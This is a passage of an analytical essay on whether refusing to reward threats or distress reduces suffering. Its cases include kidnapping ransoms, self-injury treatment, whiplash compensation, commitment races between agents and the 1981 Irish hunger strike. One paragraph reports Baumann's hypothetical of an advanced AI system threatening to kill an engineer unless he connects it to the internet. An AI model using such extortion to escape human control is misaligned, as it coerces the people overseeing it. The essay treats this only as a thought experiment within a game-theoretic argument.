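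Exposure does a different kind of damage, because it changes how people interpret the rest of the record. A kidnapper might think it equally likely that a government always refuses and that it gives in half the time. He then hears of five cases with no reported concession. If concessions always become public, he can be 97 percent sure that the government is firm, and he estimates his chance of a reward at 1.5 percent. If half of all concessions stay hidden, he can be only 81 percent sure, and his estimate is nearly 10 percent. If all of them stay hidden, he learns nothing from the five cases and his estimate remains at 25 percent. With a reward of 100 and a cost of 20, he goes ahead only if all concessions stay hidden.

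A scandal like that of 1986 moves kidnappers towards the last situation, since they learn from it that a government may have made concessions that haven't been discovered. Genuine refusals before and after the scandal are then less convincing. Jenkins includes this breach among the things that blurred perceptions of American policy, but there is no measure of how far belief in the policy fell, and it may not have been high to begin with.

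The case of Peter Theo Curtis, an American journalist whom al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate held for 22 months, suggests how hard it is to convince kidnappers that nobody paid a ransom. Qatar negotiated his release in 2014. His family and the American and Qatari governments all denied that anyone had paid a ransom, but nobody explained why the group had let him go. Qatar had reportedly helped to broker ransoms for European hostages, so people speculated that it had given the captors something for Curtis too. Even if the denials were true, other kidnappers had little reason to believe them.

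## Whether the distress depends on the reward at all

A kidnapper can fully believe a refusal policy and take a hostage anyway, because he wants something he can get even if his demands are refused. Some distress also doesn't depend on how anyone responds, as when a person in severe pain cries out whether or not help comes.

### Four kinds of producer

The effect of refusal depends on what keeps the suffering going, which differs among four kinds of producer ("manipulator" fits some of them badly). A planner weighs the expected reward against the drawbacks of suffering, so announcing a policy of refusal can stop him if he believes it. A learner doesn't plan but repeats what has been rewarded, like a child who screams because screaming has brought a parent before. Announcements don't affect her, and she changes only after experiencing refusal, usually more than once. A compulsive producer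 suffers just as often however others respond. A producer with a side benefit weighs the consequences as carefully as the planner, but gets something besides the responder's reward that makes the suffering worth producing.

In the earlier illustration, a relieved case counted as 2 and an unrelieved one as 5, so yielding in 100 cases gave a total of 200. The table gives the total for 100 cases of each kind under refusal, assuming that no other responder steps in and that learners eventually stop.

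| Producer | Just after the announcement | After long experience of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Planner who believes the policy | 0 | 0 |
| Learner | 500 | 0 |
| Compulsive | 500 | 500 |
| Side benefit larger than the cost | 500 | 500 |

Most responders face a mixture of these cases. Suppose that 45 of the 100 cases come from planners, 30 from learners, 15 from compulsive producers and 10 from people with a large enough side benefit. The announcement stops only the planners, and total suffering rises from 200 to 275. Once the learners have stopped too, it falls to 125. In the long run, refusal reduces suffering only if planners and learners account for more than 60 percent of cases, the same threshold as for recognition (1 − h/H). If 80 percent of cases depend on the reward, but only three quarters of the people behind them respond to the policy, then 60 percent of cases stop and total suffering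 is unchanged.

The same person's distress can also depend on the reward at one time and not at another. A child may first cry because her ear hurts, then keep crying after the infection clears because crying brings company. A parent in the next room can't tell the difference by the sound.

### Finding out what a behaviour earns

Clinicians who treat self-injury in people with developmental disabilities use functional analysis to tell these cases apart. They vary what follows the behaviour and see when it becomes more frequent. Typically, an adult gives attention only after the behaviour in some sessions, and lets the person break off a task after it in others. In a third set, the person is alone, so nobody can supply a reward. The clinicians compare these with sessions that have plenty of attention and no demands. If the behaviour is frequent mainly when it brings attention, attention is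 probably maintaining it. If it continues when nobody is there, the reward is probably the sensation itself.

Iwata, Pace and colleagues (1994) summarised 152 such analyses in *The functions of self-injurious behavior*. Over 11 years and about 4,000 sessions, they had assessed people referred to them for help. Escape from tasks or other unpleasant situations maintained the self-injury in 58 cases (38 percent), attention, food or objects in 40 (26 percent), and sensory effects in 39 (26 percent). Eight people had several causes at once, and seven had uninterpretable results.

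Only about a quarter of the cases therefore fitted attention-seeking, the explanation a tired carer is most likely to give, even when cases involving food and objects were included. Escape was more common, and for those people ignoring the behaviour can reward it. If a pupil hurts himself to escape a lesson and the teacher walks away, she has ended the lesson, as he wanted. To withhold the reward, she would have to keep him safe and calmly carry on, perhaps with an easier task.

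When the reward is sensory, other people's responses don't maintain the behaviour. For the responder, it therefore counts as compulsive, even though the person may be getting something from it.

A crude calculation with the earlier costs shows that withdrawing attention is harmful as a general rule but useful when limited to the people whose behaviour depends on the reward. Suppose that attention brings some relief in all 152 cases, and that withdrawing it ends the behaviour in the 40 cases where attention or objects maintain it. Giving attention every time produces a total of 304. Withdrawing it from everybody leaves 112 people without relief and raises the total to 560. Withdrawing it only from the 40 lowers the total to 224.

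The clinicians spent an average of 6.5 hours assessing each person to learn this. Most responders can't do anything similar, since a passer-by can't observe a beggar under four conditions and nobody can run repeated trials on a kidnapper. The percentages also don't carry over to other groups, because everyone in the sample had a developmental disability and a problem serious enough for a referral. Even for them, the sessions identified only what could maintain the behaviour during a test, and a busy household may reward it in several other ways.

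### When the reward stops

In behavioural research, extinction means withholding a reward that used to follow a behaviour. For a learner, this is the equivalent of a refusal policy. The behaviour may get worse before it improves, which is called an extinction burst.

In *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995), Dorothea Lerman and Brian Iwata examined 113 sets of treatment data and found bursts in 24 percent, fewer than many clinicians had assumed. The rate was 36 percent when extinction was the only treatment and 12 percent when clinicians combined it with something else. Side effects seem to be more common with self-injury. In *Side effects of extinction* (1999), Lerman, Iwata and Wallace examined 41 data sets, all on self-injury, and found bursts or increased aggression in nearly half. Bursts occurred in 62 percent of cases when clinicians used extinction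 alone and 15 percent when they combined it with other procedures. Clinicians had chosen the treatments, so differences between patients may explain some of the gap, but it is large and appears in both reviews.

A more recent review by Muething and colleagues (2024) again found bursts in 24 percent of 108 cases, according to a summary in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*. The bursts faded within the session. But when clinicians stopped the treatment and later restarted it, the new burst was no smaller, so a responder who stops refusing and then starts again may have to go through another full burst.

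These rates understate how much suffering extinction can add at the start. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* explains that a burst counts only if the behaviour rises above its highest level while it was still rewarded. Someone who hurts herself as often as before but no longer gets comfort afterwards is worse off, even though she has not had a burst.

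Suppose a learner has 10 episodes a week, each causing 2 units of distress with relief and 5 without, and that under refusal the number of episodes halves every week. Refusal causes 50 units in the first week, against 20 for yielding, and its cumulative total doesn't fall below that of yielding until the fifth week. If a burst brings 15 episodes in the first week and the number halves from there, this takes until the eighth week. A carer who gives in during the burst loses most of the benefit and may teach the learner that it takes more episodes to get a response. Everyone on every shift also has to refuse, because behaviour that is rewarded only now and then can last a long time.

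Improvement may not be permanent. In functional communication training, a therapist teaches the person a harmless way to ask for whatever the behaviour used to bring, then gradually makes that reward less frequent. *Prevalence of resurgence* reports that at this stage destructive behaviour often rose again to levels that were clinically unacceptable. The combined treatments still look better than bare refusal, since the person keeps some route to the reward. (Help that comes regardless of the behaviour is another option, and it depends on fewer conditions.)

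Some autism-rights activists reject extinction altogether. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* quotes one of them, Ram, who wrote that extinction "doesn't care about trauma, in fact it can cause trauma". The review replies that Ram gives little argument for this, and that extinction means only that the behaviour no longer produces the reward. The person can still get attention during the rest of the day. This is a fair point about the definition, but it doesn't settle what extinction is like for a person who had no other reliable way of getting someone to come. If she stops hurting herself but is lonelier than before, it is wrong to count her as a deterred case with no suffering.

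### Depression as bargaining

Most people who injure themselves have no developmental disability, and researchers usually learn about their reasons by asking. *Non-suicidal Self-Injury in Adolescence*, a review, describes a common scheme that divides these reasons into effects on the person's own feelings and effects on other people. Most studies find that the most common reason is to relieve feelings such as anger or tension. When people recorded their moods during the day, they reported feeling increasingly lonely, sad and overwhelmed before an episode.

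*The prevalence of Nonsuicidal Self-Injury (NSSI) in a representative sample* found a similar pattern in the German population. People who had injured themselves rated relief from unpleasant inner states at 2.25 on average, and rated both getting something from other people and escaping something unpleasant from them at 1.64. Those who had injured themselves more often rated the inner functions higher, but the social ratings were not associated with frequency.

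These self-reports may be inaccurate, because a learner may not know what maintains her behaviour, and few people like to admit that they wanted attention. The social ratings were also well above zero. Still, if the answers are roughly right, the sympathy a responder withholds was not the main reason for most of the behaviour.

Edward Hagen, an evolutionary anthropologist, gives other people's responses a much larger role in his account of depression. In *The Bargaining Model of Depression* (2003), he compares it to a labour strike. Someone is stuck in an arrangement that harms her, and she can neither leave the people who benefit from it nor force them to change it. She withdraws from work and from caring for others, which hurts people who depend on her and gives them a reason to offer better terms. One of his main examples is a new mother with too little support, whose partner and relatives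 also want the baby to do well.

Hagen extends this to suicidal behaviour, which puts at risk everything the person might contribute in the future. The signal is believable because somebody whose life was going well would have too much to lose by sending it. Hagen claims that evolution favoured such responses because they tended to bring help, so the person need not plan them consciously.

Syme, Garfield and Hagen (2016) compared this account with ethnographic descriptions of suicidal behaviour and found more support for it than for a rival theory in which a suicide benefits the person's relatives. This evidence is limited because an ethnographer is more likely to hear about a death that followed a public quarrel than one that followed years of private illness. Suicidal behaviour would also be linked with conflict if conflict simply made people miserable.

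Many clinicians object to any description that makes patients sound manipulative. Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who developed dialectical behaviour therapy for people at high risk of suicide, argued in her 1993 treatment manual that clinicians see the effect of a patient's behaviour and wrongly infer that she intended it. If a patient's family rushes to the hospital after she attempts suicide, that doesn't show she made the attempt to bring them there. The label can also do harm, because staff who think a patient is manipulating them have a reason to respond coldly, and a patient who notices this has a reason to hide the next crisis.

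Hagen's account does not include this accusation, because it concerns what a response may have evolved to do and leaves open what the patient has in mind. Staff on a busy ward can easily overlook this distinction, though, because "bargaining" sounds like something they ought to resist.

Even if Hagen is right, his account gives little support to refusal. The strike works as a signal because the grievance is real. If the family refuses and the woman gives up, her visible distress ends but the arrangement that harmed her remains. The earlier arithmetic assigned no suffering to deterred cases, but here each one involves some amount of suffering, g. In the better of the two splits, refusal deterred 50 cases and produced total suffering of 190, against 200 for yielding. If g exceeds 0.2, a tenth of the suffering in a relieved case, refusal produces more suffering than yielding.

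The possibility of death makes refusal even harder to justify. If the average harm from an unrelieved case is 200 instead of 5, because some cases end in death, more than 99 percent of cases would have to depend on the reward for refusal to reduce suffering. Nobody responding to a suicidal person can know that the share is anywhere near that high.

### Whiplash claims in Saskatchewan

The best-known test of withdrawing rewards across a whole population is also hard to interpret, mainly because people may stop reporting distress without ceasing to feel it. Until 1 January 1995, people injured on the roads in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan could claim compensation for pain and suffering. The province then moved to a no-fault system that did not include such payments. Whiplash, a neck injury common in car collisions, was a natural choice for study because doctors rely heavily on what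 patients report to assess it.

Almost none of the claimants need have been pretending. If a claim depends on continuing pain, a person whose neck hurts after a crash may rest it too long and dwell on the pain, which may slow his recovery without his intending it. The reform also met several conditions that refusal policies usually fail to meet. The law bound the insurer, claimants would soon learn of the change, and they had no obvious second insurer to ask for the same payment.

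Cassidy, Carroll and colleagues, in *Effect of eliminating compensation for pain and suffering* (2000), examined claims filed between July 1994 and December 1995. Of 9,006 potentially eligible claimants, 7,462 met their criteria for whiplash. Claims fell from 417 per 100,000 people in the last six months of the old system, which compensated pain and suffering, to 302 and then 296 in the next two six-month periods. The median time from injury to closing a claim was 433 days under the old system, then 194 and 203 days in the two later periods. Claims fell by 43 percent among men and 15 percent among women.

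Claims from July to December were 29 percent lower in the second year than in the first, a comparison that removes any effect of the season. The burden of open claims, measured as the claim rate multiplied by the median duration, fell by about two thirds. Cassidy and colleagues concluded that ending the payments was associated with fewer whiplash injuries and a better prognosis. But they compared one province with itself over time, so anything else that changed in January 1995 could have contributed.

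The new system changed a good deal. Lorie Terry's commentary *Insurance Research and Medical Ethics* (2002) points out that it left almost no room to sue even for economic losses. Two chiropractors, Arthur Croft and Michael Freeman, write in an article for MPA Media that claimants who needed care beyond six weeks had to enter rehabilitation and counselling programmes run by doctors the insurer employed, and that some patients may have given up their claims to avoid these programmes.

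Croft and Freeman's most important objection is that closing a claim doesn't show that the patient has recovered. The researchers had sent claimants health questionnaires at five points over a year, but the paper did not use them to compare people's pain before and after the reform. The government insurer that stood to save money also funded the study. Merskey and Teasell (2002), in *A Troubling Story*, called the affair the most troubling in decades in the field of pain, insurance and medical research. The critics have interests of their own, though these don't make the objection wrong. Croft and Freeman say openly that a chiropractor will fight to keep a claim open so that treatment can continue.

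A later analysis, *Association between neck pain intensity, physical functioning, depressive symptomatology and time-to-claim-closure*, followed 5,398 of the Saskatchewan claimants to see how their health related to when their claims closed. A 10-point increase in pain lowered the rate of claim closure by 13 to 24 percent under the old system and by 18 percent under the new one. Depressive symptoms lowered it by 37 percent under the old system and 36 percent under the new one. An early closure is therefore a sign that a claimant is doing better than others in the same system.

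These associations don't show that claimants as a group did better after the reform. Suppose a stricter insurer closed every claim in half the time, regardless of how the claimant felt, and nobody's neck improved. People in less pain would still close their claims first, so the associations would look the same as before.

*Legislative change is associated with improved health status in people with whiplash* (2008) measured health directly in New South Wales, Australia, which also abolished payments for the pain and suffering of whiplash. It compared people injured before the change with two groups injured after it. Interviewers who did not know the hypotheses telephoned each group two years after injury. Average disability, on an index where higher is worse, was 38.0 percent in the 1999 group, 31.8 percent in the 2001 group and 30.1 percent in the 2003 group. Pain also declined.

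This is better evidence that people can recover at least as well without the payments. But New South Wales also introduced treatment guidelines at the same time and allowed claims to be accepted and treatment to start earlier. It took away one reward and made relief easier to get, much like the clinicians who combined extinction with another treatment. All three groups also came from insurance data, so the comparison leaves out anyone who was hurt but no longer bothered to claim.

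The three-group calculation depends on whether suffering fell along with claims. If the 29 percent of claims that disappeared in Saskatchewan were cases of suffering that no longer arose, and the other 71 percent went unrelieved, the ratio of deterred to unrelieved cases was about 0.41. Refusal then reduced suffering as long as losing the payment made each remaining case less than 41 percent worse. That seems likely, because compensation for pain often arrived more than a year after the injury and can't have relieved much of it. But if the missing claimants were in as much pain as before and merely stopped filing, the reform reduced only the number of claims, and everyone who lost a payment was a little worse off. The claim figures are compatible with either reading. The Australian results make the first more plausible for whiplash, though they don't show how much of the improvement came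 from ending the payments.

### What kidnappers gain without a concession

Kidnappers with a side benefit are easier to understand than patients or claimants, since they often have a plan and sometimes explain it. Jenkins, who considered indifference to American policy the likeliest reason for its failure, lists what terrorists can get from a hostage when nobody concedes anything:

- publicity, which they almost always obtain
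- higher status than rival groups, and a place among the actors that governments have to take into account
- a shield against bombing and other military action
- fewer foreign investors, aid workers and missionaries in the area
- a political crisis for a government they oppose
- recruits, and more leverage over other countries whose citizens they hold
- an excuse to kill the hostage and blame an obstinate government

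Lebanon in the 1980s shows how other benefits can outweigh money. Jenkins advised the Catholic Church after Father Jenco's kidnapping. The Church was unwilling to pay a ransom, but the captors didn't want one. While they waited for their comrades' release, holding hostages made them important in the civil war and protected them from American retaliation. These benefits lasted only while they kept the hostages, so they benefited from each month of stalemate. The last surviving hostages came home in 1991.

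Some kidnappers ignore a government's policy even though they have no side benefit. Jenkins thinks most of the 118 kidnappings of Americans with unknown perpetrators were by criminal gangs who wanted cash and didn't mind whether it came from Washington or from a family. These gangs are ordinary planners with another responder to turn to. If the family pays, the government's refusal has produced a displaced case, whereas refusing a group that wants a shield leaves an unrelieved one.

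Publicity falls between a side benefit and a concession. In 1976 Croatian separatists hijacked an American airliner and demanded that five newspapers print their manifesto. The newspapers printed it, and the government did not interfere because American officials considered publicity acceptable to give. The hijackers got what they had demanded, although the government did not believe it had conceded anything.

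Some of the benefits on Jenkins's list depend on the refusal itself. A group that wants an excuse to kill a hostage needs a government that says no, and a long standoff probably makes for more news than a quick and quiet ransom. The earlier condition for producing suffering, p·R + B > c, leaves this out. If F is what the manipulator gains only when the responder refuses, he goes ahead when

p·R + (1 − p)·F + B > c

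If R is again 100 and c is 20, with no other side benefit, a manipulator who values refusal at 30 never stops, because even certain refusal is worth more to him than c. If he values refusal at 150, more than the reward, a more credible policy makes the kidnapping more attractive. This may describe the Islamic State's taking of American hostages, if Gilbert is right to suspect that the group set its demands too high for anyone to meet.

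Unlike people in compulsive distress, such people still weigh consequences, so other measures can influence them even though a refusal policy can do little. Trager and Zagorcheva make this argument about terrorists in *Deterring Terrorism* (2006). They accept that if terrorists care enough about their cause, even a small chance of success will outweigh a large chance of punishment. But a group also relies on less committed supporters, and governments can deter some of them early in the preparations for an attack. Governments can also threaten the political aims of the committed members, who may value those aims more than their lives.

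Trager and Zagorcheva's main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of its political goals and let it know that it would lose these concessions if it worked with al-Qaeda. Trager and Zagorcheva think this was the best available way to keep the two groups apart. The governments had to give the rebels something worth losing, which a strict rule against concessions might have forbidden.

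## Who commits first

A refusal policy can only influence decisions that manipulators have yet to make. Suppose a government announces on Monday that it will never again pay a ransom, and every kidnapper believes it. The announcement comes too late to prevent Sunday's kidnappings, though it may shorten some of them, because a captor who expects no money might release a hostage rather than keep guarding him. It also comes too late if a kidnapper has already sent out a gang that he can't call back, even if the gang has not yet taken anyone.

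### What it costs to start refusing

Suppose 100 cases are under way when a responder begins to refuse. Using the earlier figures of 2 units of suffering for a relieved case and 5 for an unrelieved one, refusal adds 300 units across these cases. If the responder kept yielding, 100 new cases would arise each year, with a total of 200 units. If refusal deters 60 of these, displaces 20 and leaves 20 unrelieved, the yearly total falls to 140. At that reduction of 60 units a year, the policy takes five years to offset the initial 300. With the 50/20/30 split, the reduction is only 10 units a year, and it takes thirty years.

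This delay occurs even though every manipulator here believes the policy from the first day, so reputation doesn't explain it. A responder who has to win belief gradually will wait longer. The calculation also makes the strong assumption that the manipulators, their costs and the size of the reward stay much the same for thirty years. The people who bear the initial 300 units get none of the later benefit. A hostage's family could accept every figure here and still object that the government is using him to protect strangers.

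A cut-off date would avoid most of this. The responder relieves the 100 existing cases as before and refuses only those that begin after the announcement, so the policy reduces suffering from the first year. The responder must be able to tell when a case began, which is easy for a kidnapping but hard for a beggar's injured leg. The responder must also keep the date secret until the announcement, because manipulators who hear of it in advance will hurry to start before it. An extra 150 cases at 2 units each would cancel out everything the exemption saved.

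The government may also lose credibility, because kidnappers will see it pay 100 ransoms after swearing them off. If their doubts reduce the yearly saving from 60 to 10, then after six years the stricter policy overtakes the one with a cut-off date. I would be surprised if doubt always reduced the saving that much, since a clear date is easy to explain, but a responder can't be sure in advance.

### Two agents who can read each other

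If refusal can't affect someone who is already bound to go ahead, a manipulator has a reason to bind himself before the responder does. In the earlier example, Alice threatens to destroy Bob's $10,000 unless he sends her $1,000. Pressing the button would cost her $500, and she would not press it after a refusal if she were still free to choose. Now suppose she can bind herself to press it unless he pays, and he can bind himself never to pay.

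| | Bob has bound himself to refuse | Bob can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Alice has bound herself to press | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 |
| Alice has not | No change | No change |

Alice does best to leave Bob alone if she knows that he is bound, and Bob does best to pay if he knows that she is. If both bind themselves without knowing that the other has, she presses the button and he loses everything.

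Agents who can predict each other well may still face this problem. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann considers two agents who can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The manipulator would give up if it foresaw that the responder had committed to refusing, but the responder would give in if it foresaw that the manipulator had committed to carrying out the threat. Predicting each other's commitments doesn't determine which agent commits without waiting to see what the other does. Baumann finds no obvious solution, and he can't say whether better prediction on both sides would favour the manipulator or the responder.

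When only one agent can predict the other, the worse predictor may even have the advantage. Suppose Alice can foresee everything Bob will do, but he can't see what she has decided. She has to take his commitment to refuse into account, and she knows that her own commitment can't make him give in because he can't see it.

This helps Bob only if he has actually bound himself. In another of Baumann's examples, an advanced AI system demands that an engineer connect it to the internet, and threatens to kill him if he refuses and it later takes over the world by other means. The AI can predict the engineer much better than he can predict it. Baumann doubts that the AI could make its threat credible, since it would have no reason to carry out the threat after winning, but he still suspects that most people would give in if they had not prepared.

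Paying costs Bob $1,000 and a threat carried out costs him $10,000. By the earlier recognition threshold, he gains from committing not to pay only if this prevents more than 90 percent of the threats he would otherwise face. If Alice has already committed to carrying out her threat, his commitment prevents nothing and costs him an extra $9,000.

### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what happens when many agents understand the advantage of committing early. It mainly concerns future AI systems, which might be able to bind themselves by rewriting their own code. The agents in the argument are "consequentialists" in the narrow sense that they choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether someone created their present options maliciously. They are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and can't retaliate, and cowards,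 because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to stop them. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the others do.

Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, told her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. A toddler can't commit to that. If she could, her parents would have to choose between giving her candy whenever she demanded it and following a rule of refusing, which wouldn't help her once she was already turning blue.

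Who commits first depends on whether each agent knew of the other's commitment when it made its own, not on clock time. Someone who commits on Tuesday without knowing about another person's commitment on Monday isn't responding to it, and may lock both of them into a fight. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver wins by visibly throwing out his steering wheel, but if both drivers do this at the same moment, they crash.

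Agents can also clash when neither intends to bully anyone. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that commit early to punishing bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are respectable definitions of a fair division, but they can give different answers. Suppose agents A and B have $100 to divide, and A has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains and gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have received, so A gets about $33 and B about $67. If A will fight for its $50 and B for its $67, their demands total $117, which is more than the $100 available.

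A refusal policy can cause the same trouble, because it has to define what it refuses. Someone the responder accuses of manufacturing suffering may think he is resisting a bully, and may have promised himself never to back down.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee this and choose better commitments, because the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough. They would all be better off if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing before the others. He is unsure how serious the problem is, and in ordinary life reputation usually limits it. For example, a child may refuse to hand over lunch money, however credible the first bully's threat is, because paying would attract more bullies.

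Some commenters on the post argue that only agents who give way to commitments get caught in races. An agent that refuses unfair demands, or accepts them too rarely for them to be worth making, therefore gives others no reason to commit early. This works against agents who adjust to the policy, but another agent may already have committed to a different idea of what is fair.

Another suggestion is to make one's own commitment before looking at what the other side has done. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) relied on this at first, but its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thought the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, still treats the problem as open. *CLR's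 Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) notes that commitments can help, because one agent can promise to cooperate if and only if the other has made the same promise, but that they can equally let several parties lock in incompatible demands.

### Refusing those who committed earlier

A more ambitious reply is to refuse manipulators even if they committed first. An "updateless" agent chooses the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation, and keeps to it afterwards. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions that such an agent might ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible.

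Suppose a responder refuses everyone except manipulators who can no longer back down. Every manipulator would then have a reason to make himself unable to back down. In the earlier example, all 100 would do so and collect the reward, and total suffering would be 200, the same as under constant yielding. If the responder makes no such exception, a manipulator who foresees this knows that committing early will bring him the drawbacks of the threat and no reward, so he has no reason to commit unless he gets something else from it.

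The reasoning depends on the manipulator having foreseen the policy when he committed. Using the earlier figures, and assuming nobody else rewards the manipulators who go ahead, refusal reduces suffering only if more than 60 percent of manipulators foresee it and stay away. An updateless responder who had known beforehand that few manipulators would predict its policy would have chosen to yield. Updateless responders therefore don't always refuse, though people sometimes write as if they did.

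If a manipulator committed without thinking about the responder, the responder's refusal can't have influenced his decision. Derek Parfit gives an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). You and I share an island, and you force me to work for you by threatening to blow us both up with a bomb. You always carry out your threats, and each of us can see what the other is disposed to do. I escape by making myself someone who ignores threats, since you would then gain nothing by making one. But one day you forget that I have changed and threaten me again, this time for a coconut. I refuse, and you blow up the island. Parfit thought it was rational for me to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it when I knew that would kill us both for no benefit. An updateless agent would reply that a disposition to ignore threats is useless if it lapses whenever someone makes one.

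I agree with Parfit about the coconut, at least if nobody else is watching. If others are watching, refusal may deter them, but this is the ordinary argument from reputation and doesn't require the manipulator in front of you to have predicted anything. A responder could also try to yield only to people who plainly hadn't considered its policy, but manipulators would then benefit from avoiding news of the policy or pretending to have missed it.

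A manipulator who can't revise the plan presents a similar problem, even after learning of the policy. Suppose Alice sets a timer to press her button at noon unless $1,000 reaches her account, then goes where nobody can contact her. At eleven Bob announces that he never pays. If she could have foreseen this when she set the timer, his policy might have prevented the threat. If he only thought of it at eleven, she couldn't have foreseen it, and refusing costs him an extra $9,000. Human responders are usually in this position, since they adopt a policy at a particular time, often because of a crisis. Even if they decide then to be updateless, that doesn't change what a kidnapper could have predicted earlier.

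The hardest opponent is a manipulator who reasons the same way. He can argue that if he dropped his threats whenever a responder had committed to refusing, every responder would commit. So he carries out his threats regardless, to make sure that responders gain nothing by committing early. Each then has a policy designed to remove the other's advantage from committing first, and the result is the top left cell of the table, where Alice loses $500 and Bob loses $10,000.

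Alice can be this stubborn more easily than Bob can. As before, she gains on average if more than a third of the people she threatens give in. But a manipulator gains only if somebody eventually gives in, while a responder who refuses gets what he wants whenever nobody threatens him. Refusal therefore has some advantage when many responders share the policy, but this doesn't protect Bob if Alice committed hoping he would be one of those who give in.

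Baumann suggests that an updateless manipulator might give up extortion. Before knowing its place in the world, such an agent might have been as likely to receive threats as to make them, and extortion destroys value overall. The argument works only if the agent believes that its own decision is strongly correlated with those of other potential threateners. It seems weak when applied to a kidnapper, who has little reason to think that sparing a family makes anyone more likely to spare his own.

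Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, but he writes that he is now glad he couldn't actually commit to anything at the time.

### The 1981 Irish hunger strike

In 1981, republican prisoners in Northern Ireland went on hunger strike one after another to pressure a government that had publicly refused their central demand. Many people object to calling any political protest manipulation, and many would find it offensive here. The prisoners risked their lives for treatment they believed they were owed. A hunger strike fits the definition of manufactured suffering because the strikers cause their own suffering to win a concession, but the definition doesn't settle whether they deserve it.

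The dispute concerned special category status, which exempted paramilitary prisoners from uniforms and prison work. Britain had introduced it in 1972 after an earlier hunger strike by IRA prisoners. The government withdrew it in March 1976 for people convicted from then on, according to Melaugh's *The Hunger Strike of 1981*, a chronology from Ulster University's archive on the conflict. This cut-off date, of the kind discussed above, left two groups of paramilitary prisoners under different rules. In September the first prisoner sentenced under the new rules refused to wear a uniform and wrapped himself in a blanket. By 1978 more than 300 others were refusing to wear prison clothes or follow normal regulations.

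The prisoners and the government disagreed about the default. If it was the regime before 1976, the prisoners wanted back something the government had taken away, but if it was the treatment of ordinary criminals, they were demanding a privilege. Some of the prisoners took their case to the European Commission of Human Rights, which found in June 1980 that their conditions were self-inflicted but also criticised the government for being inflexible.

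Seven prisoners began a first hunger strike together on 27 October 1980, and 23 more joined on 15 December. The strike ended on 18 December, after 53 days, with Sean McKenna, one of the original seven, close to death. Republicans claimed to have a document that would have met many of their demands. The Irish Times' *Hunger strikes* describes confusion over the details of a deal, and Bobby Sands, the IRA's leader in the prison, said the British had gone back on it.

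Sands stopped eating on 1 March 1981, the fifth anniversary of the withdrawal of status. The day before, Phoblacht's *Force Thatcher to turn again* (1981) had told republican readers that the government must be forced to "reverse its refusal" and that this could be done. The strikers' supporters therefore knew about the refusal and thought the government would give way. On 3 March the Northern Ireland Secretary, Humphrey Atkins, told Parliament that there would be no political status regardless of the strike, and two days later Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, said the same in her *Speech in Belfast*.

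This time the prisoners joined at intervals. In the first strike, McKenna's condition had forced a decision for all seven men at once. Now the government faced one death after another, and new strikers replaced those who died. If it had a 10 percent chance of giving in each time a man was dying, and each occasion was independent, it would have about a 35 percent chance of holding out through ten. But the occasions weren't independent, because after Sands died, it would have been harder for the government to explain conceding to the next man and harder for the later strikers to stop.

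| Prisoner | Died in 1981 | Days on hunger strike |
|---|---|---|
| Bobby Sands | 5 May | 66 |
| Francis Hughes | 12 May | 59 |
| Raymond McCreesh | 21 May | 61 |
| Patsy O'Hara | 21 May | 61 |
| Joe McDonnell | 8 July | 61 |
| Martin Hurson | 13 July | 46 |
| Kevin Lynch | 1 August | 71 |
| Kieran Doherty | 2 August | 73 |
| Thomas McElwee | 8 August | 62 |
| Michael Devine | 20 August | 60 |

Neither side thought of itself as the bully. In her *TV Interview for ITN (Ulster visit)*, Thatcher said, "You can't compromise with violence, ever." In a statement on the Hunger Strike Commemorative Web Project's website, Francis Hughes had explained the need for a second strike by saying there was "no white flag" and would be "no surrender".

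The two sides nevertheless had some room to compromise. On 4 July the strikers said they didn't object to changes to the prison regime applying to all prisoners, so the government could have made changes without granting republicans a special status. Talks through a Catholic commission broke down four days later, when the commission accused officials of retreating from earlier offers. Six of the ten deaths came after the strikers' statement. A quicker agreement may not have been possible, since the two sides still disagreed about work and association, but the refusal to grant a separate status no longer explained the whole deadlock.

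The strikers could not make their commitment fully binding, because a hunger striker can start eating at any time and, once unconscious, can't stop his relatives from asking doctors to treat him. Paddy Quinn's family did this on 31 July, day 47 of his strike, and other families followed. The last six strikers stopped on 3 October, after it became clear that all their families would intervene. The relatives ended the suffering without the demand being granted. The government could not easily have done this itself; Atkins had said in April that it would not force medical treatment on Sands.

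Three days after the strike ended, James Prior, who had replaced Atkins, announced that prisoners could wear their own clothes at all times. He also allowed more visits and free association between neighbouring wings, and restored up to half of the remission that protesting prisoners had lost. Prison work remained unresolved, though Melaugh notes that the authorities eventually conceded this too. The government never restored political status by name, but the prisoners got much of what it had included.

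Republicans also gained a great deal from the refusal itself. Sands won a seat in the British Parliament in April while on hunger strike, by 30,492 votes to 29,046. About 100,000 people attended his funeral. Melaugh calls the strike a huge propaganda victory that helped make Sinn Féin, the republican political party, a serious electoral force. The prisoners can't have counted on all this, because the seat became vacant only after Sands had stopped eating, and the IRA leadership outside the prison had opposed a second strike.

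Even so, it is hard to credit the government's firmness with reducing suffering. Ten prisoners died, and Melaugh attributes another 62 deaths outside the prison to the upsurge in violence. Any benefit would have to come from deterring later protests. Prisoners considering another strike could remember that the government had let ten men die, but also that the survivors were soon wearing their own clothes.

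## Whether manipulators can turn to other responders

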